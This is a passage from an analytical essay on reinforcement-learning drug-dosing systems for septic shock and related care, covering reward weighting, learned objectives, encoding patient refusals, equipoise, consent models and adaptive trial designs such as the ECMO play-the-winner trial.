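$$r_t = -w_{\text{pain}} \cdot \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{\text{pain}_t}{\text{pain}_{\max}} - w_{\text{death}} \cdot D_t,$$

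where $D_t$ is 1 in the last hour if the patient died by 30 days after discharge, and 0 otherwise. For the pain-only policy, the researchers set $w_{\text{death}}$ to zero. For the joint policy, they made it ten times $w_{\text{pain}}$.

Training kept both policies close to doctors' usual doses on average. They differed most for patients with many other illnesses, where the pain-only policy moved towards more opioid and less propofol than doctors had used, while the joint policy cut the opioid and relied more on propofol.

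Romero-Hernández and Camara measured how closely the doctors' doses had matched each policy and correlated that with deaths. They did not estimate how many patients would die under each policy. Mortality was slightly higher when doses matched the pain-only policy more closely (a rank correlation of 0.119) and lower when they matched the joint policy more closely (−0.316). Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain, and this association was stronger for the joint policy.

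The mortality figures are weak evidence because the pain-only policy resembled the dosing of patients with more illnesses, who were more likely to die anyway. The researchers call the findings preliminary and warn that they do not show causation. The difference in dosing is more certain, since it comes from comparing the two policies directly and does not require guessing what would have happened to any patient. Adding one term to the reward reversed the opioid advice for some of the frailest patients.

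Choosing ten to one was also a moral decision. Taken alone, the ratio means accepting up to one extra death per hundred patients to lower average pain by a tenth of the scale. But the training also discounted future rewards by 1% an hour. At the start of a seven-day stay, a death at the end therefore counts for less than a fifth of its full penalty. Pain during the stay is discounted less because most of it comes sooner, so with constant pain the effective ratio is nearer four to one. An ethics committee that approved "ten to one" without asking about the discount would have approved a different trade-off from the one used in training.

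### Learning the goal from doctors' notes

Some researchers try to avoid choosing weights by hand. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, learned a reward from the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. The researchers then paired patients with different scores and fitted a reward under which the better-scored course would usually earn more. If $R_i$ is the total reward over patient $i$'s course, the fitted chance that $i$'s course is better than $j$'s is

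$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}.$$

Pairs with a wider gap in scores counted for more, as did summaries with more detail about the sepsis treatment. The final dataset covered 25,370 intensive-care stays.

Patients whose treatment was closer to the resulting policy spent more days free of organ support and came out of shock sooner. Both associations were stronger than for a policy trained on survival alone, and the two policies had about the same association with mortality. Tan and colleagues adjusted for age and severity, and a policy of random doses showed only weak or inconsistent associations, so this is better evidence than the sedation correlations. It still doesn't show that the policy would help, because the policy favours light treatment, which often goes to patients who are less ill in ways the adjustment misses.

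The notes do give a fuller picture of recovery than a record of who died. But the researchers still had to tell the language model what a good outcome is, and their instructions contain the value judgement:

| Score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Abrupt death, possibly avoidable |
| 2 | Expected death after a long decline or overwhelming illness |
| 3 | Survival with very severe lasting damage, or close to death |
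| 4 | Survival with significant continuing illness |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The scoring system ranks every survival above every death. A patient discharged to a hospice, or with a plan not to escalate treatment, will usually get a 3, the same score as someone with catastrophic brain damage. But a patient who asked for comfort care and received it might consider that a success.

Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). The clinicians used the same five categories as the model, so this shows that the model applied the scale as doctors would, but not whether patients would accept the scale.

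The scale also implies a value for $v$ that nobody chose. If the reward rose in equal steps, scores of 3 for a severely disabled survivor, 5 for a healthy one and 2 for an expected death would put $v$ at one third, and the system would choose dose B for everybody. The training does not guarantee equal steps, so the actual value could be quite different.

Under the instructions, new and lasting dialysis counts as a serious loss, but a patient who was already on dialysis before admission loses no marks for leaving on it. This rule is worth copying because it measures each patient against her own earlier health, which partly addresses the concern about patients with existing disabilities.

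*medR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the sepsis reward. Here too, the researchers decide part of what the system aims for, because their prompt requires one component of the reward to fall as the dose rises. That preference for gentle treatment may be sensible, but it would penalize giving 0.30 µg/kg/min to the woman with the perforated bowel, whatever the records showed about survival. Zhao concludes that learning a reward from preferences or language does not remove the value choice, and asks developers to trace each term of the reward back to what a patient, clinician or other affected person wanted.

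### McDougall's argument

McDougall makes the best-known objection to fixed goals in *Computer knows best* (2019). Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and advised against, and ranked them by disease-free survival.

McDougall starts from shared decision-making, in which the doctor brings medical knowledge and the patient brings her own values. The best treatment can therefore differ between two patients with the same disease. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine two equally ill people with three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them six more months, with considerable suffering. One has settled his affairs. The other wants to be there when her daughter gives birth in six months, so chemotherapy may be right for her but not for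 him.

Watson's ranking put longer life first for both. McDougall objects that this value may not be the patient's own. She also objects that, because the system doesn't state the value behind its ranking, doctors and patients may take the top item for the correct answer and never discuss what they are trying to achieve. She calls for "value-flexible" systems, in which each patient's values shape the ranking. Di Nucci read her as an alarmist, and McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she saw opportunities as well as risks. A system that prompted patients for their values could lead to conversations that busy doctors now skip.

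Her argument needs some adjustment for an unconscious patient, who cannot share in any decision. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes overriding a competent patient's judgement from acting for someone whose capacity is reduced, which intensive care doctors do every day. Someone else has to decide for an unconscious patient, and should go by what is known of that patient's values. The objection to a fixed reward is that it applies the developers' values instead.

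### Three replies, tried on a patient who cannot answer

Suppose the woman with the perforated bowel is now unconscious on a ventilator, she could be given dose A or dose B, and the software recommends A.

One reply to McDougall is that clinicians can adjust the advice afterwards. Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish delegating advice from delegating a decision, and in theory a system like Watson only advises, leaving the decision to the doctor and patient. McDougall anticipated this reply and argues that a patient's values should drive the ranking, rather than being considered only once the list is finished. Di Nucci and colleagues nonetheless accept that a company's choice of outcome makes one contested option the default.

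The unconscious woman's doctor may know that she dreaded dependence on others, but the screen shows only dose A. It doesn't show that a lower dose would reduce her risk of disability, or how much it would reduce her chance of survival. The software can't provide this information if its developers trained it only on deaths. The doctor could only guess at an adjustment, and the patient can't object.

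Another reply is to show the likely outcomes of each option. Where outcomes conflict, Zhao recommends showing the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no outcome can improve without another getting worse. Muralidharan and colleagues would add a statement of which values would justify the recommendation. In this case it might read: "Dose A suits a patient who would consider life with severe disability more than about three-quarters as good as a healthy life." In their hypothetical system, a language model could write this justification even if the dosing software had reached its recommendation in a different way. That could make a bad recommendation sound reasonable, so for dosing it would be safer to calculate the statement from the estimated outcomes.

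This works much better for the unconscious woman. Her daughter only has to judge which side of the threshold her mother would fall on, which will be clear for many patients, rather than put a number on her mother's life. The doctors can ask once and apply the answer throughout the stay, since nobody can hold this conversation every four hours. But small errors in the estimates can change which dose is better. If dose A saves 78% of patients rather than 80%, the threshold moves from 0.76 to 0.87, and a patient at 0.8 should switch from A to B. The display should therefore show a range for the threshold, and neither dose is clearly better for a patient within it.

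The remaining option is to let patients decide how much weight each outcome gets. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) describes a method that estimates patients' preferences from questionnaires, uses them to weigh a treatment's benefit against its toxicity, and updates them at each stage. The method is meant for chronic diseases, where patients return and can answer again. For intensive care, Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, tested policies that let the user change the weights at the time of use. Their two goals were survival and a shorter stay, which they treat as a saving of resources. Saving resources is a legitimate concern for a hospital, but a relative asked for the patient's priorities should not have to weigh the patient's survival against the supply of beds.

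Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that weights can capture enough about a patient. A questionnaire that covered everything would be too long to use, a short one would miss things like the birth of a grandchild, and the answers can change overnight. The unconscious woman cannot fill in a questionnaire. A patient awaiting planned surgery could do so beforehand, but she would be rating a life she has not experienced, and might rate it differently after living it for a year. For an emergency patient, the weights have to come from an earlier written statement, a relative, or a default.

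Hospitals can test whether any of these arrangements works. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring how well the chosen treatment fits the patient's values, as research on patient decision aids does. In septic shock, only survivors could answer questions about this fit, and few of them may be people who would have accepted a higher risk of death to avoid disability. Hospitals would therefore also have to ask relatives of patients who died.

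The most workable arrangement combines parts of these replies. Developers can train the policy several times, changing $v$ each time. If all the versions recommend the same dose, nobody needs to ask about the patient's values, because they would not change the order. If the versions disagree, the display should show the outcomes and the threshold, and the doctors should consult whatever the patient wrote or told her family.

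When a patient's wishes are unknown, the hospital needs a default value for $v$. Setting it at 1 prevents a stranger's low opinion of disabled life from counting against a patient's survival, but it also means more patients will survive in a state that some of them would have risked death to avoid. With a lower value, fewer patients will survive in that state, but some will die who would have accepted it. Since neither choice is neutral, the hospital's ethics committee should set the default openly, after hearing from former patients and disabled people, rather than accept the developer's.

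### Keeping prohibitions out of the bargain

Some limits should not depend on weights at all. Zhao warns against representing absolute exclusions only as large penalties, because a system that maximises a total can accept the penalty when other gains outweigh it. For example, if a patient has refused blood transfusions, perhaps on religious grounds, software that only subtracts a large penalty for recommending a transfusion could still recommend one.

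On the AI Clinician's scale, each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points of reward. If giving blood carried a penalty of 50 points, the software would still recommend it whenever the predicted gain in survival exceeded 25 percentage points, which is exactly the situation the patient's refusal was meant to cover.

A penalty above 200 would outweigh any gain in survival if the software were certain to incur it. When a forbidden event is only possible, the software multiplies the penalty by the event's estimated probability. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1% chance subtracts 10 points, which a survival gain of more than five percentage points outweighs. With a penalty of 100,000, a chance of one in a thousand counts as much as losing 50 percentage points of survival, so the software would withhold useful treatment over tiny risks that it cannot estimate well. Routine processing can also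 weaken a penalty. To keep training stable, Tan and colleagues cut off the most extreme 1% of rewards at each end and compressed the rest into a range from −1 to 1, a step that would also greatly reduce a rare, enormous penalty.

It is safer to remove forbidden treatments from the list before the software chooses:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \text{permitted}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

The developers must apply the same restriction when they calculate $Q$. Otherwise the software may choose a dose whose estimated value depends on a later transfusion that the patient will never receive. This method works for treatments, which a hospital can withhold, but not for events such as an irregular heartbeat, which a hospital can only make less likely. Such events need an explicit limit on risk and a clinician who can step in.

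The software's list of treatments must also be detailed enough for the rule to work. Tan and colleagues counted blood products together with other intravenous fluids. A system built that way cannot follow a patient's refusal of blood until its developers list blood products separately.

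## Treating the first patients: trials, equipoise and research consent

Even if a system passes every check on old records and has a defensible goal, the committee won't know whether patients do better with it until a hospital treats some patients on its advice and compares them with others. Yet developers train these systems on past records because they consider experimenting on patients unacceptable. A hospital that accepts that view without qualification can never run the comparison.

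Skipping the comparison to escape the problem would be risky. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to work out when doctors should add vasopressin to norepinephrine. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* gives the main figures. Doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of patients, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37 µg/kg/min. The learned rule would have started it in 87%, at a median of 0.20. Treatment that followed the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

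A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin, VASSPR, was already under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho started vasopressin when norepinephrine reached either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. The result came out in October 2026 and showed no benefit from the earlier start among 3,959 patients, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). The learned rule might still be right, because VASSPR tested two fixed thresholds, whereas the rule also took account of how ill each patient was. But a hospital that had switched to early vasopressin because of the 0.81 would have expected fewer deaths, and the trial provides no reason to think the switch reduced them.

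### Trial and error, and a trial

The contradiction comes from using the word "experiment" for both exploration and randomised trials. In most of its other uses, reinforcement learning software explores by trying an action partly because little is known about it, observing the result and adjusting. On an intensive care ward, this would mean giving some patients a dose because it was informative, with no limit fixed beforehand and no comparison group. Zhao rules out such exploration but still wants randomised trials where the risks demand them.

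A controlled trial also exposes patients to a treatment that may be worse. Before the first patient enrolls, however, the investigators write down the dosing rule, the outcome they will measure, the number of patients and the conditions for stopping, and an independent committee judges whether the risk is acceptable. The investigators then assign treatments at random, which makes the results reliable enough to be useful. A trial too small to answer its question loses most of its justification, because patients take the risk without producing an answer.

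### Equipoise and its critics

A doctor is supposed to give each patient the treatment she thinks best. She cannot do that in a trial that assigns treatments at random, unless she has no idea which is better. The lawyer Charles Fried called this state equipoise in the 1970s. If each doctor had to be in equipoise herself, nearly all research would stop, because most doctors already prefer one treatment and the rest would form a preference after the first few results.

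In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a more workable version, clinical equipoise, which exists when the expert community honestly disagrees about which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers one treatment may still enrol her patients if she accepts that well-informed colleagues prefer the other. Peake and Macdonald (2026) rely on this idea in reporting ARISE FLUIDS, an emergency department trial. They state that, in early septic shock, equipoise exists between giving more fluid and starting vasopressors sooner with less fluid.

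It is harder to say whether equipoise exists for a learned dosing system. Experts disagree about vasopressor doses, but most have no opinion on whether a policy with 750 patient states should choose the dose. Equipoise requires disagreement on that second question, so the retrospective evidence must be good enough that an informed intensivist could reasonably expect the software to do better, while others reasonably doubt it.

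*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* points out that some sign of benefit may be needed to justify testing a system on patients, and early research usually has none. The paper, written by the developers of an assistant for mechanical ventilation, proposes asking clinicians whether they can tell the software's recommendations from those of real doctors. If they can't, the advice is probably no more dangerous than ordinary care. This helps address the risk but doesn't show any benefit, since advice that looks just like a doctor's may be no better.

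Equipoise can also hold for the policy as a whole but fail for a particular recommendation. The woman with the perforated bowel is 72, and her blood pressure is already on target. Tripling her norepinephrine, as the software recommends, would probably push her pressure well above target, and in the Japanese trial older patients assigned to a high target died more often. An expert who thinks the software may be better on average can still think this recommendation is probably bad. The protocol therefore needs either a list of recommendations that must not be followed or a cap on how much the dose can change in one step, and her doctor must be free to refuse.

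Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected clinical equipoise in a 2003 critique, arguing that it treats a trial as a form of medical care. They argued that research aims at knowledge for future patients, and that investigators owe participants a question worth answering, risks in proportion to its value, and honest consent, rather than a doctor's loyalty. On this view, it can be acceptable to give someone a treatment that experts think is slightly inferior, just as it can be acceptable to give healthy volunteers a drug that cannot help them.

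Their description of research is accurate, and it spares investigators from pretending that randomisation is personal care. But it depends heavily on consent, which most patients in septic shock cannot give. Equipoise, the requirement that neither treatment be known to be worse, gives patients who have not agreed to take on risk for the benefit of others some of the protection that consent would otherwise provide. It therefore matters more in a vasopressor trial than in a trial whose patients can read the form and decline.

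### The experiment nobody records

Another argument is based on how patients are treated outside trials. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) looked back at 155 patients treated in one intensive care unit during 2023. The unit's protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Doctors followed it for 98 patients (63.2%). Of the other 57 patients, 19 got vasopressin earlier than the protocol specified, and 38 reached the threshold without getting it.

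Other hospitals follow different rules. One unit adds vasopressin at 0.1, and Peltan and colleagues chose both 0.1 and 0.4 because each lay within the range of ordinary American practice. So a patient's treatment depends partly on where the ambulance takes her and who is on duty. Defenders of trials say she is already in an experiment, but one that has no protocol and produces no result. The British paediatrician Richard Smithells remarked in the 1970s that he needed permission to give a new drug to half his patients but could give it to all of them without permission.

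De Nadal's figures show how little such variation in treatment teaches, even over a year. In-hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment for severity and several other factors, the odds of death were still about twice as high when doctors departed from the protocol (odds ratio 2.27, interval 1.08 to 4.85). The protocol may save lives, or doctors may depart from it when a patient is already failing in ways the record misses. De Nadal does not draw a causal conclusion.

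The argument's weak point is its assumption that treatment varies for no reason. A doctor who withholds vasopressin may have noticed that the patient's fingers are turning blue, and randomising that patient would replace the doctor's judgement with chance. If the variation comes from local habit, the patient loses nothing by being randomised. VASSPR allowed for both cases by having hospitals make one threshold the default while letting doctors ignore it for any patient.

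The argument also covers only treatments that doctors already give. It supports a trial comparing two vasopressin thresholds in common use. It gives much less support to trying a dose that hardly any doctor would order in the circumstances, which is the kind of dose a hospital would buy the software to recommend. For those doses, the developers need evidence about the risk, and they have to gather it in stages.

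### The AI Clinician at the bedside

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and checked the AI Clinician's recommendations against them before any live test. Such a check can remove plainly dangerous advice, but it detects only the hazards listed in advance.

The developers then planned a silent trial, which they call shadow mode. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 15 adults with sepsis in two NHS trusts, the bodies that run English public hospitals. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, a record held by the UK research authority, lists a planned length of about 19 months and a favourable ethics committee opinion from January 2022. Off-duty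 intensive care doctors looked at the recommendations in batches of records without patients' names.

The registry entry states that no patient consent was required. The investigators planned to exclude anyone who had used the national opt-out for research on their data, as well as some patients on medical grounds, such as those not expected to survive 24 hours. Doing without consent seems right for a silent trial, where the main risk to a patient is a breach of privacy. But a problem arises if reviewers see the output while the patient is still on the ward. If the software alerts an off-duty doctor that a patient is getting far too much norepinephrine, she can hardly stay silent to protect the study. The protocol should either specify whom she calls or delay the review until it can no longer affect care.

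Fifteen patients are enough to find out whether the data feed works. They cannot establish that dangerous advice is rare. If the software gave no dangerous advice to any of $n$ patients, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a silent trial of 15 patients finds no errors, the system's true error rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 300 patients and no errors, that limit falls to 1%. A silent trial costs little and harms nobody, so there is no good reason to limit it to 15 patients.

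The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes the software running at the bedside in real time in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. The trial-tracking site Syfrah (2023) lists planned dates of February to June 2023. Nobody has updated the record since that February, and it contains no results.

The doctors' questionnaire is the most useful part of the design. Doctors report whether the suggested dose looks appropriate, too high or too low, whether they will change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if the dose were to be given automatically. The last answer lets the investigators estimate how often doctors would stop a closed-loop system, without having to connect anything to a pump. Even a low rate could matter, because if doctors would stop one dose in 20, independently at each of the 18 four-hour decisions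 in three days, about 60% of patients would have at least one dose that a doctor wanted to stop.

The questionnaire answers need careful interpretation. The questionnaire draws a doctor's attention to the dose, which would not happen with a pump running by itself at four in the morning. If she says she would have stopped a dose, that shows only that she disagreed with it.

The consent arrangement is also harder to defend here than in shadow mode. The registry classes the study as observational and lists the data opt-out as patients' only choice. But if a doctor sees 0.30 on the screen and raises the infusion, her patient has received an experimental intervention. The investigators could prevent this by having the doctor enter her order before the advice appears and keep to it unless the advice reveals a mistake. If they want to see whether the advice changes treatment, they are studying an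 intervention and should use a form of research consent that other sepsis trials use.

A randomised comparison would come after that. A Cleveland Clinic pilot, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, randomises when a prompt to start vasopressin appears on the doctor's screen, with 300 patients planned. A learned system could be tested the same way, with its advice shown for half the patients. Doctors might then apply what they had learned from the advice to the other patients, which would shrink any difference between the groups. In VASSPR, each hospital used one strategy for all its patients and switched every month, which reduces this problem.

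### How far the insulin systems have got

Developers of insulin-dosing systems have taken more of these steps, which is easier when a dose's effect appears within hours. RL-DITR, a reinforcement-learning system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, began in simulation. Its developers then compared its doses with those of junior and intermediate-level doctors, including in a review by assessors who did not know who or what had chosen each dose, and the software did better. Next, they used it to guide the treatment of 16 patients for a few days. The patients' average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severely low or dangerously high blood sugar.

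All 16 patients received the software's doses, so there was no comparison group to show whether the software caused the fall in blood sugar. People admitted with high blood sugar usually improve on a ward, where they eat regular meals and staff adjust their insulin every day. Sixteen people are about right for a study like this, which is meant to catch early harm and practical faults. But even if none of the 16 has an episode of severe low blood sugar, the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

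*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) reports a trial in which investigators randomised 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in the endocrinology wards of three medical centres between October 2021 and September 2022. For five days, 75 patients had their insulin set with iNCDSS, a decision support system, and 74 had it set by senior endocrinologists. The main outcome, the share of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, averaged 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the doctors. The estimated difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

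This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the software was not worse than the doctors by more than a stated margin. The margin was 6 percentage points, or about 86 fewer minutes a day in the target range. The lower end of the interval was −2.7, well within the margin, so the software passed, and a loss of more than 39 minutes a day is unlikely. Because the interval also includes zero, the trial does not show that the software was better than the doctors.

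That is a good result, since matching a senior endocrinologist would be valuable in a hospital that has few of them. But blood sugar is a stand-in for the irreversible harms that doctors hope to prevent over decades, namely blindness, kidney failure and heart disease, and five days is too short to see any of them. The trial was also too small to rule out rare catastrophes. Even if none of the 75 patients in the software group had suffered a particular catastrophe, its true rate could still have been almost 4%.

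A committee can reasonably accept a margin of 6 percentage points for time in the target blood sugar range, a possible loss of 86 minutes a day, because the patient's blood sugar is measured again in a few hours and someone corrects the dose. The same margin for mortality would mean accepting up to six extra deaths in every hundred patients. A sepsis trial that aimed to show the software was "as good as" doctors would therefore need a far smaller margin, which would require many more patients.

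Take the gain that the software predicts for the woman with the perforated bowel, from 70% survival to 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% level, a trial with two equal groups needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30\times0.70 + 0.27\times0.73)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}550$$

patients in each, or about 7,100 altogether. That is nearly fifty times the size of the insulin trial and well above VASSPR's 3,959. A smaller trial could use blood pressure as its outcome, but pressure is a poor guide to survival.

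### Varying one patient's dose on purpose

CURATE.AI takes the route that septic shock closes off. It learns from the patient in front of it, and its developers first used it for chemotherapy. Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, tried it on outpatients in Singapore between February 2022 and October 2023. For a single drug at dose $c$, the software fits a curve to the patient's own response,

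$$R(c) = x_0 + x_1c + yc^2,$$

and recommends a dose from the lowest part of the curve that meets the target. To draw the curve it needs the patient's response at three different points. The researchers kept every recommendation within the drug's standard range. Patients gave informed consent, people with cognitive impairment could not join, and the doctor made the final decision on each dose.

Sumner and colleagues hoped for 40 patients and recruited 18. Only three reached the stage of getting recommendations, which was to last up to four monthly visits. Most of the others had stable readings and never had enough dose changes to complete their curves. Doctors were also hesitant to change an established dose more often than usual. The software produced usable advice for two of the three patients who got that far. For one, it recommended 7.5 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, at all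 four visits, the same dose the doctor gave. For the other, it recommended 36–38 units of insulin, while the doctor gave 34 until the last visit and then 38.

The method fits a curve with three coefficients, which passes exactly through any three points, so three readings are not enough to estimate how much of the pattern is noise. Adding more volunteers would not fix this. In a hypothetical case, a patient's systolic pressure is 140 on 5 mg of amlodipine, 130 on 7.5 mg and 128 on 10 mg. The curve is lowest at 9.4 mg, which rounds to a 10 mg dose. If the last reading had been 132, an ordinary day-to-day difference, the lowest point would be at 8.3 mg, which rounds to 7.5 mg. In the study, the amlodipine patient's recommendation sometimes changed from 7.5 to 10 mg depending on which pressure readings the researchers used. Repeated readings at each dose would help, but the patient would spend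 more weeks on doses that may not suit them.

Deliberately varying a dose like this is acceptable when each dose is one that a careful doctor might prescribe anyway, the effect appears soon and wears off, and someone is measuring it. The patient should also know that some changes are partly for learning, and be able to stop. Someone with mild, stable hypertension easily meets these conditions. A patient in septic shock meets them when the outcome being studied is blood pressure, but not when it is survival. The Singapore doctors' hesitation should also be taken seriously, because changing the dose of a patient who is doing well on 7.5 mg to complete a curve mainly helps improve the software.

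### Letting early results steer the allocation

If a trial's early patients do better on one treatment, it seems wrong to keep assigning half of the later patients to the other. Response-adaptive allocation uses the results so far to raise later patients' odds of getting the treatment that is doing better. The classic example is a 1985 trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns, which people still argue about. ECMO takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, so that damaged lungs can rest.

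Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan already had years of encouraging results with ECMO in babies who seemed likely to die on a ventilator. They did not want to assign half the babies in a trial to conventional care, so they used a "randomised play-the-winner" design. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Each draw decides the next baby's treatment. If the baby survives, another ball for that treatment goes in, and if the baby dies, a ball for the other treatment goes in.

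The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got conventional care and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. Every later baby got ECMO and lived, so the final count was 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and one death out of one in conventional care. This lopsided allocation was not especially improbable. After the first two babies, and with every ECMO baby surviving, there was about one chance in four that no later baby would be assigned to conventional care.

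Critics said that a comparison with only one baby in conventional care could not settle anything. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die, there was a one in 12 chance that it would be that baby, so the result was not strong evidence by the usual standards. Defenders answered that the earlier experience also counted, and that anyone who found it convincing should not be randomising babies at all.

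Doctors in Boston ran another trial. They randomised babies equally until one treatment had four deaths, then gave all later babies the other treatment. Four of the ten babies in conventional care died, and none of the nine on ECMO. Many people thought those four deaths were unnecessary. But past records had suggested that about 80% of such babies would die without ECMO, and in Boston only 40% did, so the doubters had been right to distrust the old figures. British investigators then ran a trial with a conventional design and published it in 1996.

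| Trial | Deaths on ECMO | Deaths in conventional care |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, randomised phase, 1989 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

ECMO did save lives, as Bartlett had believed. His adaptive design spared babies in his trial from conventional care, but the result persuaded so few people that two more trials followed, in which 102 babies were assigned to conventional care and 58 of them died. At least one of those trials might have taken place whatever he had found. Even so, a trial's results have to convince doctors outside it, and a design that protects its own participants by giving up most of the comparison between treatments may leave later patients worse off.

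Sepsis trials can use a milder form of the idea. *Effect of Selepressin vs Placebo on Ventilator- and Vasopressor-Free Days* (2019) describes an adaptive trial of a new vasopressor in 868 patients with septic shock. The investigators adjusted how many patients they assigned to each of three doses as results came in, but kept about a third on placebo throughout as a comparison group. A trial could use the same design to choose between a cautious and a bolder version of a learned dosing system, with ordinary care as the fixed group. Each version should stay unchanged during the trial, because software that keeps altering its own rule raises separate problems.

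Adapting the odds of assignment to each treatment also requires quick results. VASSPR enrolled more than 200 patients a month, so if the outcome were survival at 90 days, some 600 people would join before the first result could change the odds. The mix of patients may also change as the odds shift. If winter brings sicker patients and most of those on the software's doses arrive in spring, the software will look better than it is.

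### Patients who cannot be asked

Patients in septic shock are often sedated or confused, and their treatment cannot wait for them to recover. Investigators have three main ways to include them in trials.

In proxy consent, another person agrees beforehand on the patient's behalf. *Cytokines and Signaling Molecules Predict Clinical Outcomes in Sepsis* reports that VASST, a vasopressin trial with 778 patients, used written consent from the patient, the next of kin or another surrogate. VANISH, a later British trial, also accepted consent from legal representatives, according to *Proenkephalin A and Heterogeneity of Hydrocortisone Treatment Effect in Septic Shock*. Proxy consent gives the patient an advocate who may know her well, but a frightened relative has to take in a research protocol while the patient is critically ill. Patients whose families are far away either miss the trial or join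 it late. VASST required patients to have already been on vasopressors for six hours, which is too long to wait in a trial of dosing in the first hours.

Under deferred consent, patients enter a trial before consent is sought. *The REPERFUSE study protocol* describes this procedure for a British trial of vasopressors and blood flow to the kidneys. A doctor independent of the study decides whether the patient is suitable, and treatment begins. Within a reasonable time, an investigator asks a relative or close friend what the patient would probably have wanted. If they say she would have refused, the study treatment ends.

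The term "deferred consent" is misleading, because nobody can consent to something that has already happened. The relative can only stop the treatment that remains. In the woman's case that might be two of the three days of dosing, which still matters, but if the dose did its damage in the first four hours, the conversation comes too late. Missing consent can also bias the results. If the investigators leave out every patient whose family does not agree to the use of the data, and families of patients who died refuse more often or are harder to reach, the remaining patients will look healthier than the full group. The investigators should specify in the protocol, in advance, whether they may still count deaths among those who withdraw.

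Some trials enroll patients under a waiver, without asking anyone for consent. VASSPR did this for every adult who received a vasopressor for septic shock at its 13 hospitals. The argument for the waiver is that both thresholds were within usual care, doctors could depart from either, and each patient would have been treated at some threshold anyway. Enrolling everyone also gives a result that applies to everyone, including patients with no family at the bedside.

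A choice between treatments within usual care can still carry serious risks. In SUPPORT, an American trial published in 2010, investigators randomised 1,316 very premature babies to the lower or upper part of the accepted range of blood oxygen. More babies died in the lower group (19.9% against 16.2%), while more survivors in the upper group developed severe eye disease. The parents had consented, but in 2013 the federal research-protection office criticised the consent forms for failing to explain these risks. Many researchers objected that babies outside the trial faced the same risks. That objection is fair as far as total risk is concerned, but it doesn't address a parent's interest in knowing that her child would be randomly assigned to one end of the range.

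The right form of consent for a trial of a learned dosing system depends on how far the software may depart from what doctors do. If the trial confines it to doses that the unit's own doctors commonly give to similar patients, and they can override it, the argument for a waiver is about as good as it was for VASSPR. The hospital should still put up notices and tell survivors afterwards. That argument doesn't apply to a trial that lets the software triple the norepinephrine of a patient whose blood pressure is on target. Such a trial needs a proxy's agreement, or deferred consent if there is no time to get it.

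American rules also allow some emergency research that goes beyond usual care to proceed without consent. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research must offer participants a prospect of direct benefit. Investigators must also consult the community the patients will come from and publicise the trial before it starts. To judge the prospect of direct benefit, the committee has to return to the evidence from old records. If a handful of patients moving to comfort care could explain the estimated gain, that estimate is a poor basis for telling a community that its members stand to benefit.

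### When to stop

Investigators who check the results often will sooner or later see a difference by chance. If they test once at the usual 5% level, a useless treatment has a 5% chance of looking effective or harmful. If they test five times at equal intervals, the chance rises to about 14%. A trial therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for how strong an early result must be to stop the trial, and an independent board to apply it while the doctors stay unaware of the trend.

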